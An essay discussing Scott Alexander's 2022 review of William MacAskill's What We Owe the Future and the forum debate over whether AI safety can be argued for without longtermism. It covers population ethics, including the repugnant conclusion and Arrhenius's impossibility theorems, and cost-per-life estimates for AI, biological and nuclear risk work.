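# Scott Alexander's review of What We Owe the Future and the case for AI safety without longtermism

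## The book, the review and the forum debate of 2022

Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill coined the word in 2017, according to Steele (2022), in *'Longtermism'*, and five years later he argued for the view in a book for the general public, *What We Owe the Future*. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was one of the book's reviewers. Alexander (2022), in *Book Review*, rejected MacAskill's population ethics, the part of ethics that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. He also thought that nobody needs such a theory to see the point of making AI safe, because AI could kill people who are alive now, and they have reason enough to prevent that whatever they believe about the far future.

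Alexander and MacAskill both write for an audience shaped by effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing the most good and tries to act on them. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, helped found it. By 2022 its funders were paying for work on AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and newcomers often learned about those causes through an argument about their distant descendants. Anyone who found that argument unconvincing might lose interest in the AI work too.

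### The argument of the book

MacAskill rests his case on three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. Plant (2023) sets these out in an academic review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*.

MacAskill argues that future people count with the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail, where the shards will one day cut a barefoot child. Most people think the hiker should pick up the glass, even if the child will not come along for a year or a thousand years. Alexander also quotes a variant by a forum writer named Levin, in which the hiker comes back after ten years, sees a child cut herself on the glass, asks her age and is relieved to hear that she is eight. She did not exist when the bottle broke, so if future people don't matter, he did nothing wrong. Nobody would accept this excuse. But the child comes into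 existence whatever the hiker does with the glass, so the example is about harming future people and leaves open whether creating them does any good.

If humanity keeps its present size and lasts another 500 million years, about 50 quadrillion people will live in the future, at roughly 100 million births a year. Alexander adds his own figure of 100 nonillion (a 1 with 32 zeros) for a humanity that settles the Virgo Supercluster and lasts a billion years. He asks whether this is a trick in which the payoff is so large that people stop questioning how likely it is. He guesses MacAskill would answer that the chance of affecting all those people is more like 1% than one in a hundred million.

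It is harder to show that anyone can help future people. In *Book Review*, Alexander finds three ways to do so in the book: keeping technology from stagnating, keeping humanity alive, and improving its values before they become fixed.

MacAskill fears that economic growth will stop too early. It has to stop eventually, because growth of 2% a year for ten thousand years would make the world 10^86 times richer, and Alexander counts only 10^67 atoms within reach. But progress per researcher is already slowing and birth rates are falling. When growth slows, people guard what they have and fight over shares, which slows it further. Civilization could then stay for millennia at a level of technology that includes nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens without a good defence against either. The worry is that each extra century at that level adds to the risk of destruction, not that our descendants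 will be a little poorer. The remedy is to speed up defensive technologies without speeding up dangerous ones, but Alexander doubts that anyone can ever be sure of doing that.

MacAskill's discussion of survival borrows a comparison from Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who did most to establish population ethics as a field. Imagine three outcomes for a world of 10 billion people: peace, a nuclear war that kills 9 billion, and a slightly bigger war that kills all 10 billion. Everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which step is worse, the one from peace to the smaller war or the one from the smaller war to extinction. He thought the second was far worse, even though it adds only 1 billion deaths, because a billion survivors could rebuild and have descendants. If they die too, everyone who would have lived after them is lost. MacAskill's figure for those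 future people is 50 quadrillion, more than five million times the number killed in the smaller war.

The arithmetic works only if a life that never begins counts as a loss. Someone who denies this should find the step from peace to war the bigger one, because it adds 9 billion deaths and the other step adds 1 billion.

MacAskill also thinks it is hard to kill everybody. Greenland stays habitable under the worst plausible warming, nobody has a reason to bomb New Zealand, and an island that closes its borders might outlast a plague. He expects that if 99% of humanity died, the rest would recover. His main doubt is whether they could industrialize again, because the first Industrial Revolution ran on easily mined coal, most of which is gone. This is his second reason, besides the climate, for leaving the remaining coal in the ground.

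MacAskill leaves AI off that list because he thinks an AI takeover would, in some sense, not count as extinction, since the AI would still exist. He instead discusses AI, the danger that matters most to Alexander, mainly in connection with values. He argues that institutions and moral codes are easy to change for a while and then become hard to change. A good speech at the Constitutional Convention might have changed the American presidency or abolished the Senate, but today almost nobody tries to do either. AI could be the next thing to lock institutions and values in place, either by giving dictators perfect surveillance or by putting power in the hands of AI systems whose benevolence depends on how well people designed them.

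MacAskill's chief evidence that people can deliberately make values last is the abolition of slavery. Britain gave up a profitable slave trade in 1807 and spent almost 2% of its national income each year for the next six decades enforcing abolition, partly by suppressing the trade of others. Under an act of 1833 it also paid slave owners £20 million, or 40% of a year's Treasury spending. Alexander accepts that the campaigners ended slavery sooner than it would have ended without them, but he is not convinced that it would still exist today if they had not acted. Plant makes a similar point, arguing that even if the abolitionists brought the end forward by 300 years, which he considers a generous estimate, their magnificent achievement would matter very little on the scale of a million years.

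Plant also doubts that the conclusion follows from the three premises. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but that does not make helping philosophers a key moral priority. Showing that something is a priority requires comparing it with alternatives such as global poverty, and Plant finds no such comparison in the book.

### "You and everyone you know"

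For the review's section on AI, Alexander reused much of a post he had written that spring. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, had published a similar argument on 11 February 2022. Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, advised effective altruists to leave moral philosophy out of their introductions and rely on the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. Nanda worked on AI safety full-time but did not really identify as a longtermist. He gave somewhat more weight to people alive now than to the next generations, and much more than to distant ones.

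Alexander (2022) followed with *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”*, posted on 6 April on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. When a commenter pointed to Nanda's post, Alexander replied that he had read it but had not realized how much it overlapped with his own, and apologized for "accidentally plagiarizing him". Nanda was glad to see more people making the argument.

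The rest followed in August, as the book appeared. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made a similar case in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022). MacAskill answered Alexander in a long comment under the April post, apologizing for the delay. The comment probably dates from August, because it mentions early reviews of the book and a mixed profile of MacAskill in the New Yorker, *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* (2022), which was out by August 9. The forecaster Eli Lifland published a rebuttal of Nanda and Alexander on August 14, the book went on sale in the United States on August 16, and Alexander's review came out on August 23. Alexander then answered his readers' objections in another post.

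Alexander began the April post by complaining about the word "longtermism", which effective altruists had started putting on their funds and books. He thought it rarely helped. He suggested instead telling anyone under about 50 that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". (Unaligned AI is AI with goals other than the ones its makers meant to give it.) For the timing he relied on a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, a year that a 50-year-old reader could reasonably hope to see.

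Cotra's numbers are estimates of when such AI will arrive, but the pitch also requires the odds that it kills anyone. Alexander gave no estimate of those odds, though Nanda had.

*“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* claims three advantages for the blunt version. It presents a frightening problem without first asking the listener to accept a disputed philosophy. It avoids the accusation that people who worry about the far future neglect those who suffer now. It also focuses debate on whether there really is a high chance that we all die soon, the question most worth arguing about, rather than on whether anyone can know how their actions will affect the year 30,000. Alexander made an exception for philosophers, writing that those motivated by longtermism should say so rather than adjust their stated reasons for the sake of public relations.

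He granted that longtermists might sometimes choose differently. They might pay to raise economic growth by a hundredth of a percentage point if the gain compounded over centuries, or work on slowly shifting a civilization's values. In practice he rarely saw them do either, except for effects within the next hundred years. They might also weigh extinction more heavily against suffering. He illustrated this with a choice between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only the living would have no preference, but a longtermist would choose the chance of preventing the war.

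Alexander did not think real choices look like that. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives. Saving that many people through charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities by cost-effectiveness, costs $30 million. He thought that spending $30 million on preventing catastrophe would probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. His argument depends heavily on this claim, but he gave no estimate to support it. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, called the claim non-obvious and did his own calculations.

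### Dying soon and losing the future

Alexander's title contrasts longtermism with existential risk, but existential risk is by definition a risk to humanity's long-term potential, as van der Merwe and Stafforini pointed out within weeks in *#1*, an issue of their newsletter Future Matters. Someone who adopts that label is therefore still concerned with the far future. The two writers allowed that Alexander might just mean extinction.

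He evidently did, and many people in the debate used the word as he did. Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Existential risk is the chance that something destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. A plague that killed 99% of humanity would not be one if the survivors recovered, although for people now alive it would be almost as bad as extinction. Nanda admitted that the difference between collapse and extinction matters a lot to a longtermist and less to him.

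The confusion comes from mixing up when the disaster happens with when the lives lost to it would have been lived. Lifland makes much the same distinction. He notes that the word "longtermism" suggests trying to influence events a century away, while longtermists care about the lasting effects of events that may be only 10 or 20 years away. Alexander and MacAskill largely agree on when the disaster might happen. They disagree about whether it would be so bad because of the deaths of people already living or because of the loss of everyone who might have come after them.

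Alexander and MacAskill were also partly arguing about different doctrines. Alexander had quoted a definition that MacAskill wrote in the spring of 2020. MacAskill replied that he had since separated longtermism from strong longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be *the* key moral priority of our time, and that the book defends only the weaker claim. He conceded that the two views recommend the same actions most of the time in the world as it is, but he still preferred to promote the one he believed in.

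Readers of the April post suggested some ways in which longtermists would differ from other people. Someone who counts only the living should consider a rise in the death toll from 80% to 81% of humanity as bad as a rise from 99% to 100%, and so should see little point in refuges meant to keep a last few people alive. A longtermist wants the risk to stay low permanently, while others may be content if it stays low in their own lifetimes. A longtermist may also save money now for dangers that nobody has yet foreseen. Few people outside foundations and governments will ever face these choices.

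Alexander ends his review by observing that a person with no interest in the year 30,000 could accept all of MacAskill's advice, which is to guard against catastrophe, fight climate change, study AI safety and build institutions that prevent war. MacAskill himself stresses that he is not asking anyone to sacrifice the present. Plant, writing after the release of GPT-4 had made AI look like a present concern, says much the same as Alexander. Alexander adds one principle, which he treats as common sense, that it would be "extra bad" if humanity went extinct. This sounds a lot like Parfit's conclusion without the theory. But Alexander reasons that MacAskill must believe longtermism and concern for the present disagree on some questions simple enough for an average person to run into, or he would not have written a book to promote longtermism. Alexander could not tell from the book what those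 questions were.

One candidate is the decision to have children, which appears in a passage that Alexander quotes. In it, MacAskill lists the personal decisions, besides donations, that he thinks matter most: political activism, spreading good ideas, having children and, above all, choosing a career. If a happy new life makes the world better in itself, a couple has a moral reason to have a child, apart from anything the child will do for other people. Alexander does not think that creating happy people is praiseworthy, so he sees no such reason.

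## Is it good to create happy people? The philosophical arguments

Neutrality is the view that creating a happy person is in itself neither good nor bad. If it is true, we have reasons to leave future people a decent world, but no reason, for their sake, to make sure that they exist. MacAskill therefore spends much of a chapter arguing against it.

### The child with a mild illness

Alexander's retelling in *Book Review* starts with a child whose genes would leave it in constant pain. Having that child is wrong. If the condition were made gradually milder, having the child would at some point become exactly neutral, since not every defect makes birth a misfortune (Alexander carries a gene for baldness and sees no harm in passing it on). A healthy child is better than the mildly ill child at that neutral point, which is why a pregnant woman with a vitamin deficiency corrects it. But if having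 the mildly ill child is exactly as good as having no child, then having a healthy child is better than having none, so creating happy people is good.

The book uses a slightly different example, which Wolfendale (2022) describes in *practical reasoning* while calling the argument "truly, characteristically bad". A couple want a child, but the mother has a vitamin deficiency, and a child conceived too soon will have migraines. If they wait, they will have a different child. A defender of neutrality will find it harder to explain why they should wait. A woman who takes vitamins during pregnancy helps a child who is going to exist anyway, whereas waiting helps nobody in particular, because the child with migraines would have had a good life and now will never exist. Anyone who still thinks the couple should wait is judging outcomes by something other than their effects on particular people.

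In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander published an objection to the argument from a reader called Blacktrance. If a child is certain to exist, it is better for the child to be healthy, but parents deciding whether to have a child can't assume that it will exist. Blacktrance suggests that having no child is as good as having the best-off child they could have, so long as that child's life wouldn't be bad. If the only child they could have would get migraines, having that child and having none are equally good. If they could have a healthy child instead, having none is as good as having the healthy child, and having the child with migraines is worse than either.

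Blacktrance compares this to choosing between an afternoon at a moderately interesting museum and an afternoon losing at the computer game Civilization. Neither is clearly better, and although winning is more fun than losing, winning isn't clearly better than the museum either. Alexander finds the analogy fascinating but doubts it. If losing were exactly as good as the museum, winning would have to be better than the museum, and he suspects the only reason it doesn't feel that way is that he is bad at judging small differences.

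MacAskill's argument defeats neutrality if neutrality means that having a child and having none are exactly equally good. It is weaker against the view that the two are too different to compare exactly, which philosophers call being "on a par". When two options are on a par, a small improvement to one doesn't necessarily make it better than the other. Someone who holds this view can therefore prefer the healthy child to the one with migraines without thinking either is better than no child.

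MacAskill's conclusion also wouldn't oblige anyone to have children. Alexander says that if you accept the argument, having children is like donating a kidney or spending time with old people, in that it is good but not required. In years of talking to what he calls weird utilitarians, he has never heard one claim that preventing a birth is as bad as killing someone.

### From World A to the repugnant conclusion

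Alexander most dislikes where the argument leads. If happy lives add value, it is tempting to accept the total view, which ranks populations by their total wellbeing. Parfit saw that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would then be better than a smaller one of excellent lives, which he named the repugnant conclusion.

Alexander shows how someone could reach that conclusion without assuming the total view. He uses a scale on which 100 is the happiest a person can be, 0 is a life the person is indifferent to living, and −100 is the worst.

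| World | People | Sum of happiness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion at 100 | 500 billion | 100 |
| B | 5 billion at 100, 5 billion at 80 | 900 billion | 90 |
| C | 10 billion at 95 | 950 billion | 95 |

World B has everyone in World A plus another 5 billion people, perhaps on a different planet, who are very happy and take nothing from anybody. It seems better than A. World C has as many people as B, with higher average happiness and no inequality, so it seems better than B. Repeating these two steps leads to 20 billion people at a happiness level of 90, then 40 billion at 85, and so on down to Alexander's figure of a trillion people at 0.01.

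That last figure is a mistake. A trillion people at 0.01 have a sum of 10 billion, a fiftieth of World A's, and a chain of this kind can't end there because both moves always raise the sum. At Alexander's rate of doubling, the population passes a trillion while everyone is still at 60. The total view prefers a population at 0.01 to World A only if it has more than 50 trillion people. The argument still works with a population that large. Adding 60 trillion people at 0.001 to World A raises the sum to 560 billion, and then bringing everyone to 0.01 raises it to just over 600 billion.

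The chain needs three premises. The first is that adding people with good lives makes a world better (or at least no worse) if no one else is worse off as a result. The second is that equalising happiness while raising the average makes a world better. The third is that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A.

Some of Alexander's readers attacked the equalising step, and one thought it smuggled in communism. Alexander replied that nobody is taking anything from anyone, because the question is only which world to create, and it is an accident that we thought of the unequal one first. If we had started with 10 billion people at 95, hardly anyone would want to pick half of them at random, raise them to 100 and drop the rest to 80. This seems right, but it means Alexander can avoid the argument's conclusion only by denying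 either that adding the people at 80 was an improvement or that "better than" is transitive.

### Alexander's attempts to stay in World A

In the review, Alexander first proposes that creating someone whose life is below zero is always bad, and that creating someone whose life is good but below average is "neutral to slightly bad". The people at 80 are below World A's average, so adding them is no improvement and the argument fails at its first step. This implies that very poor people shouldn't have children, but Alexander calls their having children a very minor sin and thinks the parents' joy more than makes up for it.

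If creating a happy person is even "slightly bad", creating enough of them is worse than creating one person in agony. Suppose creating a person at 80 in World A counts as a loss of 0.001, and creating one at −100, in constant agony, counts as a loss of 100. Then creating 200,000 very happy people is twice as bad as creating the one in agony. Changing the numbers only changes how many happy people it takes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add people whose lives are good. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), he finds the same fault in theories that count a life as a gain only above some fixed positive level of wellbeing. A reader called Magic9Mushroom raised the sadistic conclusion against Alexander, and added that humanity would die out if everyone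 obeyed the rule, since somebody is always below average.

Alexander also had a fallback in case his principles failed. If a friendly AI offers him World B, he will ask whether a series of attractive switches would end with seagulls pecking out his eyes. If so, he will refuse the first switch and stay in World A, even though World B looks obviously better.

Refusing is a sensible way to deal with someone who will keep making offers, but it doesn't settle whether B is better than A. If the AI made the offer once and then left forever, refusing would protect Alexander from nothing, and he would still have to say which world he prefers and why. The repugnant conclusion also doesn't depend on anyone making the switches, since it compares two worlds that a god could create directly. If each world in the series is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Alexander later admitted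 that he wasn't sure which step to reject.

### Why no ranking is free of trouble

Magic9Mushroom had pointed him to Arrhenius's theorem, which explains why the choice is so hard. Arrhenius considers every possible way of ranking populations by the wellbeing of their members alone, and he asks that a ranking meet three conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
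- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- For some number n, adding n very happy people and one person slightly below zero is at least as good as adding n + 1 people barely above zero.

He proves that any ranking that meets them leads to the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or an anti-egalitarian conclusion. Under the anti-egalitarian conclusion, a population in which everyone is equally well off can be worse than an unequal population of the same size with lower average welfare.

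To see why, suppose a ranking avoids all three. Then some very happy population, H, must be at least as good as any crowd of lives barely worth living. Take four levels of happiness barely above zero, from level 1 (the lowest) to level 4, and a very large number m.

1. A population with everyone at level 2 is at least as good as H plus n very happy people plus m people at level 1, if the two are the same size. With m so large, the mixed population has the lower average.
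2. That mixed population is at least as good as H plus the n very happy people plus one person slightly below zero. Otherwise the ranking would be sadistic.
3. This in turn is at least as good as H plus n + 1 people at level 4, by the third condition.
4. H plus n + 1 people at level 4 is at least as good as H plus m + n people at level 3.
5. But H plus m + n people at level 3 is the same size as the population in step 1, and everyone in it is above level 2. So it is better than the population we started with.

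The ranking is circular, which is impossible. Step 4 needs a fuller explanation. H is at least as good as a population the same size as H plus the m + n people, with everyone at level 4. That population is at least as good as H plus the people at level 3, which has a lower average. So H alone is at least as good as H plus the people at level 3. If adding the n + 1 people at level 4 isn't bad, the result is at least as good as H, and so at least as good as H plus the people at level 3. If it is bad, the second condition implies that adding more people at level 3 is at least as bad.

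One way to escape this theorem is to accept the repugnant conclusion, as MacAskill does. But in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves another theorem that replaces avoiding the repugnant conclusion with a weaker and more convincing condition. So the total view has problems even for people who accept the repugnant conclusion.

After Magic9Mushroom's comment, Alexander changed his position to hold that "morality prohibits bringing below-zero-happiness people into existence" but doesn't apply to creating people above zero. He would decide about those according to his mood and the chance of a terrible result later. This removes the sadistic conclusion, since he forbids creating the person in agony and permits creating the happy ones. It may also avoid Arrhenius's 2000 theorem, whose proof assumes that any two populations can be compared, because Alexander's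 view leaves some populations unranked against each other. Arrhenius considers that escape and doubts it, because someone who cares only about wellbeing needs to explain why a very happy population and a barely happy one can't be compared. He also has a version of the theorem that doesn't require a complete ranking.

Alexander's new position treats misery and happiness differently, but MacAskill thinks that any argument against creating a miserable life is also a good argument for creating a flourishing one. Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, gives a counterexample: suffering is bad for the person who suffers, but the absence of pleasure is bad for nobody if the person who would have enjoyed it never exists. Vinding also discusses a passage in which MacAskill imagines happy children going on to lead rewarding lives and asks whether the world is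 better for their existence. These children already exist, so one may want to say yes because one wants their lives to go on, which is different from thinking it was good to create them.

### A utopia and a lifeless rock

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks neutrality is much worse than the repugnant conclusion. He was responding to a review of the book by another philosopher, Kieran Setiya, but his argument also applies to Alexander. He argues that if creating happy people adds no value, the prospect of a future utopia is no better than that of a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for everyone now alive could make up for there being no future generations. Chappell suspects that the party may appeal to us because we would be the ones enjoying it, and asks us to imagine Cleopatra making the same choice for her own generation.

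He adds that supporters of neutrality want to say a small utopia is better than an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives, but neutrality gives them no grounds to prefer either if the two populations contain different people. The total view at least ranks utopia above the rock. Alexander's revised position has the same defect as neutrality. He can object to turning World A into the enormous population because that would hurt the people in World A, but he has no grounds to object if neither world exists yet.

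The Cleopatra example is less fair than the rest. We imagine her taking something from us, but if she had held her party, we would never have existed to lose anything. The comparison with the rock doesn't have this flaw, and it is difficult to feel indifferent between an empty planet and a flourishing one. Chappell hopes for a theory in which extra lives add value but each adds less as the population grows. Arrhenius tested one such theory. In a world with a single person at welfare 100, it ranks adding one person at −1 (a score of about 94) above adding two people at +1 (about 92), which is the sadistic conclusion again.

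*Puzzles for Some*, a reply to Chappell, rejects the framework in which these problems arise. It agrees that some worlds are better than others, but sees no reason to believe that a single ranking of total wellbeing applies in every context, or that happiness can always change by the small steps the chain requires. The bars in a philosopher's diagram may not correspond to any societies we could describe. This position is close to Alexander's refusal of the first switch, but better supported. Chappell commented that the reply seemed to give up on ethical theory and settle for a way of making decisions. That is a fair description, and many people would be content with this approach, though it leaves them unable to use a theory to argue that MacAskill is wrong.

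### How bad is a life barely worth living?

MacAskill's other defence is that the repugnant conclusion may not be so repugnant. He was one of 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers who signed a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it leads to the conclusion, and that its other properties matter too. They neither accept nor reject the conclusion itself, and their reasons differ. Some think our intuitions fail with very large numbers, or that we picture ourselves in the happy population and judge selfishly. Others point out that the enormous population could probably never exist. Alexander wrote that he hated to disagree with twenty-nine philosophers, but he does, because avoiding the conclusion comes first for him.

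Another of their reasons is that we may imagine lives barely worth living as worse than they are. A reader called Petey told Alexander that someone at 0.01 is far from suicidal, since most people in history lived in conditions we would dread and still wanted to go on living. Alexander concluded from the studies in MacAskill's book that about 10% of people today have lives below zero. The people in Parfit's imagined population would then live roughly like an American at the tenth percentile, who earns about $15,000 a year or is close to being diagnosed with depression.

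The zero point is much less certain than this suggests. The book relied on two small surveys, according to *Global life satisfaction distribution* (Grilo, 2022). People in Ghana and Kenya put the zero point at 0.6 on a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale, and a British study put it between 1 and 2. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread comes from the wording. One research team got an average answer of 1.26 when it asked British people at what point life is no longer worth living, and 5.30 when it asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance. Most of the samples had fewer than 130 people, but a survey of 1,800 in Brazil, China and Britain gave estimates of 2.39 and 2.54.

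Grilo also estimated how life satisfaction is spread across 142 countries, assuming that people in different countries use the scale the same way. If the neutral point is 0.949, about 6% of humanity falls below it. The share would be more than a fifth at 2.82, the average that Dupret and Plant report, and more than half at 5.30.

A higher zero point makes Parfit's crowd better off and the repugnant conclusion easier to accept, but it also creates a problem for Alexander's revised position. If one birth in ten produces a life below zero, and the other nine add no moral value, then every decision to have a child carries a moral risk with no possible moral gain. Taken strictly, this would favour letting humanity end with the present generation. Alexander could say that he only meant to forbid creating a child the parents expect to be miserable, but then he needs to explain why the risk doesn't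 count.

Alexander replied to Petey that he finds it repugnant to make people sadder and poorer than they could have been in order to fit more of them in. This objection doesn't depend on where zero is. "I genuinely don't care how big the population is," he wrote.

### Trusting the stronger intuition

Several readers took this as an attack on philosophy. Alexander had joked in the review about defeating philosophy's entire point, but in the follow-up he insisted that he was doing philosophy like everyone else. People who consider the repugnant conclusion may feel both that each step is valid and that the result is bad. Someone who feels the first more strongly has discovered that the result is fine. Alexander feels the second more strongly, so he infers that one of the steps is wrong, even if he can't find it. He would accept whatever conclusion an argument about facts led to, and if he learned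 that animals suffer he would have to care, because he already thinks suffering is wrong. But if someone tells him to treat potential people like real ones and he notices that he doesn't care about them, his answer is "then you can't make me".

This is a respectable method, since people often know that a proof has gone wrong before they find the error. Late in life, Parfit came to disagree, calling it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible. But Arrhenius's theorem supports Alexander, because it means that everyone has to reject something plausible, and there is no neutral way to decide what. Still, his method can't persuade anyone with opposite intuitions. It also commits him to taking his other intuitions seriously, including the one that human extinction would be "extra bad".

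Neutrality doesn't help him with that one. If creating happy people has no value in itself, extinction is bad mainly because the people alive at the time lose the rest of their lives and everything they hoped for, including what they wanted for their children and the work they expected others to continue. How extinction happens also matters a great deal. A plague that killed everyone would be horrific, but if every couple freely decided not to have children, nobody would die early, though the world might be a sad place to grow old.

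Alexander also cares about how glorious a civilization is. He asks readers to compare a galaxy of only five thousand people, whose robots build beautiful monuments and do good science, with the city of Jonesboro, Arkansas, and its 80,000 residents, preserved forever in a force field. He prefers the galaxy, although it has fewer than a tenth as many people. Someone who feels this way has a reason to mourn the end of civilization without counting the unborn, but that reason doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people who might have lived.

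## Does AI risk come first if only living people count? The calculations

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander's break-even point with GiveWell's charities was spending $30 million to lower the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million, which works out to about $4,300 per present life saved on average. If only living people count, AI work beats those charities when $30 million lowers the chance by more than one in a million.

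Lifland gave future people no weight to test Alexander's belief that AI risk would still come first. Alexander's break-even point was $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, which is the same rate as $3 billion for a one-in-ten-thousand reduction. Supporters of a proposed existential risk fund hoped to achieve the larger reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion. Even $1 billion is only three times better than break-even, and nobody's estimates were accurate to within a factor of three.

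### Lifland's estimates

Lifland took his AI estimate from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, which had guessed that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and that "1%" meant a hundredth of the existing risk rather than a full percentage point. He put the existing risk at 10%, following the philosopher Toby Ord. A hundredth of 10% is 0.1%, and 0.1% of 8 billion people is 8 million, so saving each life would cost $375.

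| Cause | Cost per present life saved | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $375 | $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 (human equivalent) | Ten times as effective as global health |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | About 100 times cheaper than a published estimate |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40% chance of 5 billion deaths |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate |

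AI comes first, and at this rate $30 million would cut the risk by ten in a million, ten times the reduction Alexander needed. Lifland still called the result a rough tie, because many of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. AI falls behind global health if AI safety work is more than 12 times less effective than he assumed, and behind animal welfare if it is only 1.2 times less effective.

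The result also depends on the size of the risk. Nanda argued that a 1% chance of extinction from AI is enough to justify working on it. At 1%, with everything else unchanged, the cost rises to $3,750 a life, which is slightly less than for global health but more than for everything else in the table. At Nanda's own estimate of 10–20%, the cost is between $188 and $375 a life.

The biological and nuclear rows use different costs, although Lifland said he was assuming the same tractability for both. For biological risk, he started from an estimate that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of a 3% risk, which comes to about $104,000 a life. He lowered this to $1,000 a life, partly because the paper he took the estimate from called it conservative and partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. That implies a cost of about $2.4 billion for each hundredth of the risk, but for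 nuclear war he used $25 billion. If nuclear work also costs $2.4 billion, it saves a life for $120, far less than AI work. If biological work costs $25 billion, it saves a life for more than $10,000 and becomes less cost-effective than global health. So someone who counts only the living might have good reason to work on preventing nuclear war instead of AI risk, even though a nuclear war would probably leave enough survivors to recover.

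### Objections to the estimates

Lifland's table also has a row for general existential risk, at $125 to $1,250. A commenter noticed that these figures came from the proposed fund and were only what its supporters thought donors should be willing to pay. They don't show that anyone has found work to do at that price. The fund's proposer replied that the figures might still be about right. But GiveWell has spent years on its estimates, and he admitted that many of his guesses came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking.

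Animal welfare comes closest to AI in the table, but it does badly if only those alive now count. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so a campaign against cages mostly helps birds that haven't hatched yet.

The biological and nuclear risks Lifland estimates are spread over a century, and nearly everyone alive today will have died of other causes by the end of it. Preventing a catastrophe in 2090 does much less for people alive today than preventing one in 2035, so Alexander's case is stronger if AI arrives soon.

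Forecasts have moved earlier. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* reports that by 2022 Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps as soon as late 2026, or a few years later. Amodei is not a neutral forecaster, but even 15 years would be soon enough. About 170,000 people die each day, so fewer than a billion of today's 8 billion would die in that time, and the ageing objection would reduce the number of lives at stake by about an eighth.

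The advantage of AI work shrinks as spending on it grows. A commenter who had written about this for 80,000 Hours estimated that spending on the main existential risks in 2021 was under $300 million a year. He guessed that removing a first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion, and a second $100 billion or more. Lifland thought that each doubling of spending might reduce risk by about the same amount. In that case, an extra dollar does half as much good once total spending has doubled, and AI work would do only as much good per dollar as global health work after spending had grown twelvefold. The commenter concluded that reducing existential risk is a contender for top priority even if only living people count, and that giving future people moderate weight is enough to make it the top priority.

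Alexander replied to Lifland that he couldn't see what question the table answered. He said an ordinary person choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages won't do this calculation. The effective altruism movement was spending more on global health than on AI and animals combined, so it wasn't acting on such calculations either. A perfect philosopher would have to consider that an AI which killed everything would also end all animal suffering, and Alexander thought there were a dozen more such issues. He admitted that he had no good answers, and that his own view depended on human extinction being "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

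This is a large concession, because the pitch about "you and everyone you know" was supposed to work without any such idea. If extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, something matters besides the people who die. Alexander can believe this without accepting anything as strong as longtermism, but he needs more than neutrality.

Yglesias instead called the whole idea of prioritizing "a little bit fake". He writes five columns a week, and if they were all about AI, he would bore his readers without helping anyone. He therefore does nearly everything he usefully can about AI in little time, and still gives 10% of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund. He had also never heard anyone say they were $75 million short of funding a plan that would probably avert extinction. Lifland replied that this reasoning makes sense for a columnist but not for someone choosing a career, and Yglesias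 agreed.

### What governments would pay

Governments already spend far more to save a life than GiveWell's figure of $4,500. Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argues that reducing existential risk would pass an ordinary American cost-benefit test, which is based on what Americans would pay to save American lives. In one version of the calculation, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $16.5 trillion to the United States. That is about $5 million for each of the 3.3 million Americans it would save on average, over a thousand times GiveWell's figure.

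With a threshold that high, the details of Lifland's table hardly matter. Even the $250 billion plan against biological risk would meet it, since the plan would save an average of 99,000 Americans at about $2.5 million each. Lifland thought the argument was good but didn't help altruists, because they should compare a project with the best use of their money anywhere in the world.

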